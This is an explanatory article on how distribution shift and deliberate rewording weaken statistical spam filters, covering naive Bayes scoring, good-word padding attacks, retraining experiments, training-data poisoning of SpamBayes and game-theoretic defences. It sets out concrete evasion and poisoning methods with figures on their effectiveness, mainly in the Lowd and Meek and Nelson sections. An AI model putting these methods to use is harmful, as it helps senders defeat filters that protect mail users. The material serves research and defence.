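# How changing word frequencies weaken text classifiers, by drift and by design

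## How a classifier uses word frequencies, and why they can change

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social media companies to find abusive posts, and some schools and publishers to guess whether a language model wrote an essay. The category a classifier assigns to a text, such as "spam" or "legitimate", is the text's label. The simplest classifiers rely almost entirely on word frequencies. Certain words appear far more often under one label than under the other, so a program with the right counts can make a good guess about a new text. A word or other feature that moves the guess towards one label is called a cue.

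But word frequencies change. News events and seasons bring words in and out of use, and some writers change their wording to get past a classifier. Either kind of change can make a classifier's word counts outdated. Spam filtering is the clearest example because the calculations are short and the senders have an obvious motive.

### Training data, test data and the assumption that links them

A developer can write a filter's rules by hand, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that such rules are fragile when data change over time. Most developers use supervised learning instead. People label a collection of texts, and a training algorithm learns from these examples how to label texts. The developer then checks the result on test data, which are labelled texts not used in training. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and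 Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. They tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month.

A good test result predicts future performance only if future mail resembles the test mail. Formally, the training data and all the texts classified later must come from the same joint distribution P(x, y) over a text's features x and its label y. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, and point out that the usual ways of measuring accuracy depend on it. In cross-validation, for example, a developer repeatedly splits one collection into training and test portions. Every portion comes from the same period and the same senders, so no number of splits will show how well the filter works on new mail.

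Published spam filters commonly report accuracy above 90 per cent, but they can do much worse on mail from other sources and periods. In *A review of spam email detection* (2022), Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues trained filters on five public collections from 2000 to 2010 and tested them on mail from 2000 to 2018. The worst error rate was 48.81 per cent, which reflects both ordinary changes in mail over time and deliberate evasion.

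### From word counts to a score

The clearest way to see what a word contributes is naive Bayes, a method that dates from 1961 and that many early spam filters used. Write "bad" for the label that the filter exists to catch and "good" for the other one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text is bad as P(text | bad) × P(bad) / P(text), and the probability that it is good has the same form. Divide one by the other and P(text) cancels:

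P(bad | text) / P(good | text) = ( P(bad) / P(good) ) × ( P(text | bad) / P(text | good) )

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the ratio of bad texts to good ones before anyone looks at the wording. The second fraction is a problem. Almost no text occurs twice, so nobody can count how often this exact one appears in spam. Naive Bayes gets round the difficulty with two simplifications: it ignores word order, and it treats the words as independent of one another given the label. The probability of the text then becomes the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

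score = log( P(bad) / P(good) ) + Σ log( P(w | bad) / P(w | good) )

The sum adds up the log-odds weights of the words w in the text. A word ten times more common in bad texts than in good ones has a weight of 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. The weight is −2.30 if the word is ten times more common in good texts, and zero if it is equally common in both. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts the score back into a probability of "bad".

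Training consists mostly of counting words. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive. "Predictable" occurs once among the 14 words of the negative reviews and never among the 9 words of the positive ones. Used directly, those counts would give the word zero probability in a positive review, and a single zero would override all the other evidence. The usual remedy, smoothing, adds one to every count. With a vocabulary of 20 words, the probability of "predictable" becomes 2/34 in negative reviews and 1/29 in positive ones, which gives it a weight of 0.53 towards "negative". "No" gets the same weight, and "fun", which occurs once in the positive reviews, gets −0.85. The new review "predictable with no fun" scores 0.41 for the prior odds of three to two, plus 0.53 for each of "predictable" and "no", minus 0.85 for "fun". The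 total is 0.62, which corresponds to a 65 per cent probability of "negative".

That sum leaves out the word "with" because it occurs in none of the five training reviews, and the method ignores words it has no count for. This is a weakness in a spam filter, because a new word, or a new spelling of an old one, doesn't affect the result until somebody retrains the filter on texts that contain it.

The independence assumption is false for real language. "Click" and "here" often appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as two separate pieces of evidence. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) notes that the method's probabilities tend to be skewed towards 0 or 1. Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek tested under the name "maximum entropy", avoids the assumption by fitting all the weights together to match the labels. Once trained,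 it classifies text the same way naive Bayes does, by adding up word weights and comparing the total with a threshold, so outdated weights hurt it in the same way.

### Two kinds of error

A filter blocks a message when the probability that it is spam exceeds some threshold. The false positive rate is the fraction of legitimate messages that the filter blocks (false positives), and the false negative rate is the fraction of spam messages that it lets through (false negatives). Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, so an operator who adjusts it can improve one rate only by worsening the other.

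The two errors rarely matter equally. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes a false negative as a slight irritation to the reader, whereas a false positive can mean that an important message disappears without trace, at least where the server deletes what it blocks. The relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold. If p is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it is better when p × (harm of a false negative) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false positive). A threshold of 0.9 suits a user who minds losing a legitimate message nine times as much as receiving spam. Fawcett mentions an early filter with a threshold of 0.999, a ratio of 999 to one.

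### How good words change the result

For example, a naive Bayes filter might use a probability threshold of 0.9 and equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, so the prior term is zero. This filter counts only the words present in a message, though some versions of naive Bayes also give weight to absent words. If a message contains two spam cues, each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate messages, its score is 4.61 and its probability of being spam is 0.99, so the filter blocks it.

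Now the sender adds a good word, meaning a word typical of legitimate text, that is ten times more common there than in spam. The score falls to 2.30 and the probability to 0.91. The filter still narrowly blocks the message, because its threshold is a probability of 0.9, or a score of 2.20. A second good word brings the score to zero and the probability to 0.50, so the message passes, even though it still contains both spam cues and the same advertisement. Lowd and Meek found that filters trained on real mail had the same weakness.

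If many senders do this, the good word itself loses its value. Suppose that it was in 1 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail when the filter was trained. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

P(spam | word) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.09

so the word was strong evidence of a legitimate message. Spammers then adopt it until it is in 10 per cent of spam as well. The probability becomes 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.5, which is what a reader would have guessed without the word, and the cue is worthless. Legitimate writers have changed nothing. If spammers overshoot and put the word in 20 per cent of their messages, the probability rises to 0.67 and the word has become a cue for spam.

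The old filter still subtracts 2.30 for a good word whose correct weight is now zero. Retraining corrects the weight but can cause the filter to block legitimate mail. For example, a pharmacist's letter might contain that good word and one word that is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Under the old weights the two words cancel, the probability of spam is 0.50, and the letter arrives. After retraining, the score is 2.30, the probability is 0.91, and the filter blocks the letter. The spammers' new wording therefore causes false negatives at first, and then some false positives once the operator has retrained the filter.

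The word happened to occur in legitimate mail but did not make a message legitimate, so spammers could adopt it. Researchers call this kind of association a spurious correlation.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that the literature had many names for it and sometimes used the same name for different things. The main kinds are easier to distinguish by factoring the joint distribution P(x, y) as either P(y | x) × P(x) or P(x | y) × P(y). In each kind, one factor changes while the other stays the same.

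| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example in email |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | P(text) | P(label given text) | Holiday greetings fill the inbox in December, and each would get the same label in June |
| In the label rates (label shift, or prior probability shift) | P(label) | P(text given label) | Spam grows from a third of all mail to nine tenths, with its wording unchanged |
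| In the relation between word and label (concept shift) | P(label given text), or P(text given label) | P(text), or P(label) | A word from legitimate mail becomes common in spam |

A shift in the label rates is the easiest to repair because it changes only the first term of the naive Bayes score, but the shift can be large. Fawcett cites one user's mail, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 0.32 to 0.9 within a single month. In log-odds, that range runs from −0.75 to 2.20, a larger difference than a tenfold cue makes. With the lower share as its prior, the filter in the worked example would have let the message through after one good word, at a spam probability of 0.82.

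Concept shift, a change in the relation between features and labels, is the hard case. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, because they come from outside anything the method learned. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the problem currently impossible to solve when both factors change together.

Researchers disagree about what kind of shift a spammer's rewording is. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "concept shift" only for a change in P(label given text). Moreno-Torres and colleagues also use it for a change in P(text given label) when the label produces the features. Spam seems to fit that description, since a spammer decides to send spam before choosing the words. By their definition, then, the adoption of a good word would be concept shift. Li, Liu and colleagues,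 in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, instead class deliberately altered texts as a shift in the inputs, because the alteration doesn't change the true label.

The two positions are compatible because they use "text" to mean different things. A person who read the whole message would call it spam before and after the padding, so the probability of the label given the full text has not changed. But the probability given the single word has risen from 0.09 to 0.5, and a filter that adds up word weights uses only probabilities given single words.

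### Natural drift and adversarial shift

These categories describe what has changed but not why. It is useful to separate the causes by whether they depend on the classifier. Natural drift is distribution shift that would happen even if no classifier existed. In an archive of one recipient's spam from 2002, Fawcett found that "christmas" surged late in the year and that the vocabulary of a bank-transfer scam surged in a single week. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials sent out a large volume of spam. The campaign faded quickly, and most of its distinctive words were soon of little use for predicting spam. Although spammers wrote these messages, the changes count as natural drift because the spammers were following the market and would have done the same without a filter.

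Adversarial shift is the part of drift that people cause by reacting to the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, identify three characteristics of it: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on which classifier is in use, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. Because the change depends on the classifier, whoever designs the filter has some influence over the drift it will later face.

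Research on performative prediction studies models that alter what they predict. In its notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, here the word weights, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Under purely natural drift, D(θ) is the same for every θ. When people react to the model, D(θ) varies with θ, so retraining a filter, which changes θ, may change the distribution again. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this can happen without anyone gaming the model. If a navigation system sends enough drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest, the road becomes congested and the prediction turns out wrong.

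Writing has cases of this milder sort. A charity whose newsletter keeps landing in the junk folder may well reword it, with no wish to deceive anyone. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) leaves such senders out of its simulated spam experiment by assuming that spammers adjust to the filter and ordinary users do not. That assumption is probably close to the truth for private letters, but it is less safe wherever honest writers know that a filter is misjudging them.

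Drift and deliberate evasion can be hard to tell apart from word counts alone. When a word becomes more common in spam, the counts look the same whether spammers started using it to get past the filter or because they were selling something new.

### What an adversary knows, and what rewording costs

How far people can react to a classifier depends first on what they know about it. Biggio and colleagues divide an adversary's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights, and any feedback the classifier gives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see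 the results, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Li and colleagues use the terms slightly differently, classifying attacks that rely on the model's numerical output scores as gray-box, while Vassilev and colleagues include confidence scores in what a black-box attacker may see.

Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if the sender never learns how the filter responded, and active if the sender can submit test messages and find out which ones it blocked. A passive attacker can still use public data on English word frequencies to guess roughly which words are typical of legitimate mail. An active attacker can test these guesses, but needs a user's access to the filter, which not every spammer has.

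Some adversaries can also poison the training data, which means adding texts chosen to corrupt the classifier. A filter that keeps retraining on incoming mail is vulnerable to this. An adversary without access to the training data can change only the messages that the trained filter classifies.

Then there is the price. A spam message has to go on doing its job after the rewording, and Biggio and colleagues treat this as a limit on which features an adversary can change and how far. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), express the trade-off as a formula. A writer whose original text is x, facing a classifier with parameters θ, picks the version x′ that maximises

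u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is the value to the writer of the classifier's response and c is the cost of turning x into x′. In the worked example the first good word buys nothing, because the filter still blocks the message. A sender who weighs costs in this way adds both words or neither, and adds both only if delivery is worth more than the trouble. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* makes the cost quadratic, so that twice the change costs four times as much, and a filter that demands larger changes quickly becomes expensive to get past.

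Changing some words also hurts the sender more than changing others. A sender can easily add an ordinary word at the foot of a message, but removing the product's name may lose the sale. Words that carry the point of the message should therefore stay useful to the filter for longer than good words do. Respelling weakens even those, because a buyer can still read a misspelt product name that has no weight in the filter.

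## 2002–2008: spam filters, the words they trusted, and retraining

Statistical spam filters became popular after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published the essay *A Plan for Spam*. Two papers on naive Bayes spam filters had appeared in 1998, but Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) reports that the better of the two filters caught only 92 per cent of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16 per cent of legitimate mail. His own caught 99.5 per cent of spam and blocked none of about 4,000 legitimate messages. He thought the earlier filter did worse mainly because its developers had ignored message headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. They had also trained it on just 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, while he used about 4,000 of each.

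### Why Graham expected filters to win

Graham's calculation was a variant of the one in the previous section. *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) gives the example of "cash", which might occur in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971, equivalent to a log-odds weight of 3.5. For each new message, the filter combined only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. This gave some protection against padding, because a spammer could add any number of neutral words without changing which fifteen words counted.

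A spammer could outweigh the spam cues only with words that were unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail. Graham argued that spammers could not know which words those were, since they included the names of friends and the vocabulary of a person's work. He received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, for instance, and no spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked almost like a password to his inbox. The argument depends on each user having a separate filter trained on their own mail.

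He also expected retraining to catch disguised words. Legitimate writers almost never respell a product name, so after retraining the respelling becomes a stronger sign of spam than the correct spelling. By August 2003, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 in Graham's filter and "V1agra" had 0.9998. The gap was unusually wide because he corresponded about spam and often received legitimate mail containing the correct spelling.

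Graham put response rates to spam as low as 15 per million messages, so spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of it would cut revenue by a factor of 20. Spammers could write blander messages, but these would presumably sell less. Tim Peters, a programmer quoted by Wright (2003) in an online discussion, agreed that spam indistinguishable from ordinary mail would beat the filters of the day, but pointed out that spammers used capitals and bright colours because these raised the response rate.

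Graham was less confident about a single filter shared by a whole network. Spammers could keep adjusting a message until it got past a copy of the filter, and one company already offered to check whether mail would pass SpamAssassin, a widely used filter. If each user had their own filter, spammers would have to send a test mailing after every change.

### The first padded messages

In January 2003 Graham wrote that spammers had not yet made a serious effort against statistical filters. John Graham-Cumming (2003), who developed the POPFile filter, said in a talk the same month that spammers had started to respond. By August some were adding random dictionary words, or passages from books and news articles. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that neither trick worked well. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail and so counted as neutral, and the borrowed passages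 didn't resemble the messages he normally received. His filter still caught more than 99.7 per cent of spam.

Another user, quoted by Farrow (2004) on a security mailing list, described spam with two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words that went straight through Bayesian filters. In December 2003, a user of SpamBayes, another statistical filter, had complained of something similar in a mailing-list thread about "spam of the future". Someone replied that random words could look legitimate only by accident, so something else in the messages must be responsible.

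An early controlled test suggests that the effect of adding words to spam depended on the filter. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), took one short spam message and made thousands of versions with between 10 and 400 added words. CRM114, a filter that looks at sequences of words, caught all of them. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", gave that label to 978 of 1,000 versions with 100 random dictionary words added. With 100 common English words, it accepted 943 of 1,000 as legitimate, and adding the original spam to its training data only reduced that number to 735.

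All of these versions came from a single message, so the test is weak evidence of how often padding would work on spam in general. Graham-Cumming also mentions a criticism in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that the messages had very little header information, which most statistical filters rely on. In his own 2004 test, only 0.04 per cent of spam padded with random words got past POPFile.

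### How many good words it took

Lowd and Meek published a much larger test in 2005. They compared naive Bayes with maximum entropy (logistic regression), using the 500,000 Hotmail training messages and the later week of test mail described in the previous section. Each user had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so both filters were shared, the kind Graham had doubted. They had weights for nearly 290,000 words and other features.

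Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail. Some of this high rate came from users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam was. At these thresholds, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights to compare how well the two filters resisted padding. They set the distance from the threshold up to the median score of the blocked spam at 1. Adding a good word with a weight of −0.01 then moves the median message 1 per cent of the way to the threshold. Any set of good words with weights adding up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

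The number of words needed depended mostly on whether the sender could find out which test messages the filter blocked:

| What the sender had | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Feedback from a short search | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262 test messages) |
| Feedback from a long search | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987 test messages) |

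The figures without feedback are the best Lowd and Meek obtained from several lists of words that were common in public English texts but rare in spam. A sender could not have known which list to choose. The list that worked best against naive Bayes was the worst against maximum entropy, where it would have taken 735 words. Lists of words chosen only for being common in English were much less useful and usually required more than 1,000 words.

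Spammers had more reason to seek feedback from a filter when more people used it. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered. For a filter protecting 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many. This supports Graham's case for individual filters, at least against senders who rely on testing.

### Why random words backfired

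Adding random dictionary words to spam made it easier to catch. In both of Lowd and Meek's filters, the average dictionary word had a positive weight, meaning it counted toward spam, so each added word tended to push the message further above the threshold. They cite Graham-Cumming's explanation that spam had become the majority of email and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from earlier padded spam than from a legitimate email.

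In 2003, Graham found that spam had a slightly narrower vocabulary than legitimate mail and that random words made almost no difference. But in 2006, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) described legitimate mail as having the narrower vocabulary, because spammers had added so many random words to their messages. This padding had turned neutral words into spam cues, just as overuse did to the good word in the previous section.

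### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Maximum entropy filtered ordinary mail better than naive Bayes, but a sender with feedback could defeat it with about a third as many words. This was because maximum entropy, which fits all its weights together, gave a few features very large weights. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail had a rescaled weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for the strongest in naive Bayes. Getting the median spam past the filter would take two good words weighted −0.63 or eight weighted −0.13.

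Without feedback, a sender could not reliably find those few powerful words, and maximum entropy was slightly harder to beat than naive Bayes. Its accuracy therefore came with a weakness that mattered mainly when a sender could test the filter.

A developer can reduce the weakness by penalising large weights during training. When Lowd and Meek strengthened this penalty, each attack with feedback needed 60 to 100 per cent more words. The filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

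### The first retraining experiment

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the good words in plausible sentences. It could give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but a patient spammer could repeat each test, and each false answer would misclassify a message. They were also sceptical of a 2004 game model by Dalvi and colleagues, which assumed the attacker knew everything about the original filter.

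For this experiment, they divided the 10,000 test messages in half. In the first half, they added good words to each spam message, one at a time, until it got past the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. They then retrained the filter on the original 500,000 messages and several copies of this half, so that the older mail would not outweigh it. They measured how much spam the original and retrained filters blocked in the second half, with and without added words.

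Before retraining, padding spam with words from the short search reduced the amount that naive Bayes blocked by 63 per cent, and words from the long search reduced it by 87 per cent. For maximum entropy, both sets of words reduced the amount blocked by more than 99 per cent. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much padded spam as they had originally blocked without padding, and the largest difference was an improvement of 1.4 per cent.

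Lowd and Meek called these results preliminary. They tested one scenario, in which the operator already had thousands of correctly labelled examples of the new spam. They also wrote that they assumed, "and hope", that an operator can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words. They didn't test that assumption, because they didn't search for new words after retraining the filter. The results cover only blocked spam, and a retrained filter may also block legitimate mail like the pharmacist's letter.

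Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, added good words to half of the spam in their training data and then tested the filters on spam with up to 500 good words. On the most heavily padded spam, adding ten words to each of those training messages raised the share that logistic regression caught by about a third. With thirty or more, the good words became signs of spam, and padding a message made the filters more likely to block it. But the training and test words came from the same list of 1,000, and Jorgensen and colleagues warn that retraining works only when the spammers' next messages contain the same good words as the last ones.

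### Did poisoning happen in practice?

Retraining also exposes a filter to poisoning, because spammers write much of the mail it learns from. System administrators were already worried about such weaknesses in 2004, when Blosser and Josephsen wrote in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that Bayesian filters had lost popularity partly because of "real and imagined vulnerabilities".

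Companies disagreed about whether spammers could defeat Bayesian filters by adding words. In a February 2006 review, Graham-Cumming found that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that added words could defeat Bayesian ones, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian product, said that such tricks had little success. Graham-Cumming also had an interest in the question, as the developer of POPFile, but he based his answer on published tests.

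People on both sides used "poisoning" to mean two things. One was padding a message so that it got through, which doesn't require any change to the filter. The other, and the only one called poisoning here, was corrupting the filter's word counts so that it blocked legitimate mail. A 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already found some evidence for this. Common English words in the spam used for training and testing reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

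Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, which lowered the spam probabilities of all the spam cues by flooding the filter with extra messages. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. The attack depended on the filter retraining itself on its own classifications, and an operator could stop it by deleting rare words from the database. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

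But in his next article, in July 2006, he and Olivier Guillion showed that when a user corrected POPFile's mistakes on three padded spam messages, the filter began to block a legitimate letter it had previously accepted.

The argument continued that October on the Linux developers' mailing list, which used a statistical spam filter called Bogofilter. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds (2006), wrote that the whole concept of such filters was flawed and that they were "trivial to get around". Gordon Cormack, a researcher who helped to run public trials of spam filters, replied that he had seen no evidence of this and asked for some. Hafting (2006) described a filter that worked "remarkably well" when retrained each month on the 20 or so messages it had failed to classify.

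Howard Chu (2006) reported that after a wave of spam with technical jargon in the subject lines, his mail program began to mark all incoming mail as spam. He noted that articles had discussed jargon as a way to get spam delivered, the opposite of what he saw. If his explanation is right, spammers used the vocabulary of his legitimate mail, and the program learned to treat those words as evidence of spam. The filter was then poisoned, perhaps without anyone intending it. This is one user's account, with no record of the filter's word counts, but it describes the same kind of failure that Guillion and Graham-Cumming had produced on purpose.

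### Poisoning 1 per cent of the training messages

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much damage an attacker could do to SpamBayes, a filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrained the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker could send messages that would end up in the training data but could not control their labels, and all of them were correctly labelled as spam.

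The attack messages contained tens of thousands of words that legitimate writers might use. When these messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000, the most effective practical version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. The attack had only a marginal effect on how SpamBayes classified spam, but users who switched the filter off would see all their spam.

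About a hundred attack messages can greatly change a word's spam probability because SpamBayes counts how many messages contain the word, regardless of their length. Suppose the training data include 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its spam probability is 0.09. Adding 100 attack messages that contain the word to the spam raises its count there to 105 in 5,100 and its spam probability to 0.67. For a word that occurs in 1,000 messages of each kind, the same attack would raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52. The attack therefore does most harm to less common words, including the names and work vocabulary that Graham had expected to protect each user's mail.

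The attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2 per cent of the messages, the same attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Each attack message must have been about 300 times as long as an average one, so an operator who checked message sizes could have noticed them.

In a second attack, the attacker tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and needed some knowledge of what it would say. In a test with 20 target messages, an attacker who could guess 30 per cent of the words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets. This attack needed far fewer words than the general one, and a victim might never find out that a message was missing.

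Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first measured the effect of each new message by training small filters with and without it, and excluded from training any message that made the results much worse. It identified every message from the general attack and wrongly excluded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because that attack affected only a future message that was not yet available for testing.

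The second defence moved the thresholds after each retraining. If an attack raises the scores of all messages, the spam may still score higher than the legitimate mail, so new thresholds could separate the two. In the experiment, this stopped SpamBayes from labelling any legitimate mail as spam. But SpamBayes then labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when only 1 per cent of the training messages came from the attacker, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

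These experiments showed that poisoning could work on a popular filter under realistic labelling rules. They did not settle the 2006 dispute over how often poisoning happened, because all the attacks took place in the laboratory.

### Judging a message in parts

A filter that could resist good words without retraining on padded spam would avoid some of this risk. Graham had suggested in 2003 that filters might learn to ignore padding, for example by checking whether the most suspicious words in a message occurred close together. Jorgensen and colleagues developed a related idea in 2008. Their filter divides a message into segments and treats the whole message as spam if at least one segment is spam. The probability is

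P(spam) = 1 − P(segment 1 is legitimate) × P(segment 2 is legitimate) × …

In the previous section's example, two good words cancelled two spam cues and brought the spam probability down from 0.99 to 0.50. Suppose the filter instead puts the spam cues in one segment and the good words in another. The first segment has a 0.01 probability of being legitimate and the second has 0.99. Their product is about 0.01, so the message's spam probability is still 0.99. Adding more good words can only bring the second factor closer to 1, which barely changes the product.

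The same rule can also cause a filter to block legitimate mail. The pharmacist's letter contained one spam cue and one good word, and an ordinary filter with the original weights gave it a spam probability of 0.50. If the two words are in separate segments, the probability is 1 − 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.92, and a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks the letter. Training can adjust the weights to reduce such errors, but some evidence of legitimacy still counts for less than it did.

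Jorgensen and colleagues tested the method on 36,674 messages from a public collection. They sorted the mail by date into eleven sets, trained each filter on one set and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half the spam in each test set. To make the filters comparable, they fixed precision at 0.9 and measured recall, the share of all spam that a filter caught.

| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall with 500 added words |
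|---|---|---|
| Segments divided by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Segments divided at the middle of the message | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Naive Bayes's recall had fallen to about 0.5. Only half of the spam contained added words, so this is roughly what a filter would achieve by catching all the untouched spam and none of the rest. The filter that put words typical of spam, neutral words and words typical of legitimate mail into separate segments lost very little recall. However, the same protection made it catch slightly less spam than logistic regression did when no words had been added.

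Cutting a message in half worked less well. This method relies on the padding being in one place, and when Jorgensen and colleagues spread the good words throughout the message, recall fell further, to 0.506. Grouping by word type doesn't depend on position, so spreading the words didn't affect it.

They also tried a logistic regression filter that ignored good words and used only spam cues. Padding had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72 per cent of spam. Spammers can easily borrow words typical of legitimate mail, but a filter that ignores those words can't distinguish an advertisement from a legitimate message that shares a few words with it.

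Finally, Jorgensen and colleagues gave the adversary perfect knowledge of the training data and the 500 words and other features that each filter used. Every spam message now contained the complete list, and all the added words were among those features, up from about a tenth in the earlier test. Recall fell to 0.057 for logistic regression and 0.743 for the filter that grouped words by type, whose precision dropped to 0.772. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes, although they thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know so much.

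## 2004–2020: the classifier and its adversary as players in a game

Retraining repairs a filter only after spammers have changed their messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to calculate the change in advance. They described spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's operator, and looked for the filter that would work best once the spammer had responded to the existing filter.

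Dalvi and colleagues argued that existing methods for learning from drifting data fell short because they allowed for changes over time but not for changes that depended on the classifier. A filter that emphasizes recent mail, for example, will eventually correct the weight of a good word that spammers have adopted. But the operator cannot use the method to learn that spammers chose the word because of its weight, or to predict which word they will choose next.

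### The spammer's cheapest disguise

In the model, the operator gains 1 for every message the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. The operator also loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message the filter blocks. These values determine the threshold for blocking a message. With a loss of 10, the odds that the message is spam must exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5, which is a probability of 0.85. With a loss of 1,000, the probability must exceed 0.998.

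The spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered and pays for every change to it. The gap is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. If change i lowers the score by gᵢ and costs cᵢ, the spammer's problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢdᵢ subject to Σ gᵢdᵢ ≥ gap

where dᵢ is 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 otherwise. The spammer goes ahead only if the minimum cost is less than the gain from delivery.

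For example, the message with two spam cues in the first section had a score of 4.61, and the threshold was 2.20, so the gap is 2.41. Suppose the sender can change three words:

| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one spam cue | 2.30 | 4 |
| Add a longer good word | 1.50 | 3 |
| Add a shorter good word | 1.00 | 2 |

No single change lowers the score enough. Deleting the cue and adding the longer word costs 7, or 6 with the shorter word. Adding both good words lowers the score by 2.50 and costs only 5, so the sender does that and keeps the cue.

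Deleting the cue lowers the score most per unit of cost, but the lowest-cost solution doesn't include it, because both pairs that do lower the score more than necessary. A spammer therefore can't always find the lowest-cost disguise by starting with the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the log-odds.

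A sender who gains 20 from delivery will disguise the message at a cost of 5. If delivery is worth only 4, the sender leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. Dalvi and colleagues give a quick test for such cases. The most efficient change lowers the score by 0.575 per unit of cost, so a budget of 4 can lower it by at most 2.30, which is less than the gap.

### Anticipating the disguise

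The operator's reply changes only P(text | spam) in Bayes' rule. The share of spam and the wording of legitimate mail stay the same. The new value is the total probability of all the original spam messages whose easiest disguise is this text, plus the text's own original probability if a spammer would also have sent it unchanged.

Suppose 400 spam and 4 legitimate messages out of every 100,000 of each kind originally contain just the two spam cues. Another 8 spam messages and 1 legitimate message also contain both good words. An ordinary filter gives this padded wording a spam probability of 8/9, or 0.89, and delivers it. But the operator can work out that the senders of the 400 plain spam messages will add both good words. The padded wording will then occur in 408 spam messages and 1 legitimate one, so a filter that accounts for the change gives it a spam probability of 408/409, or 0.998,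 and blocks it.

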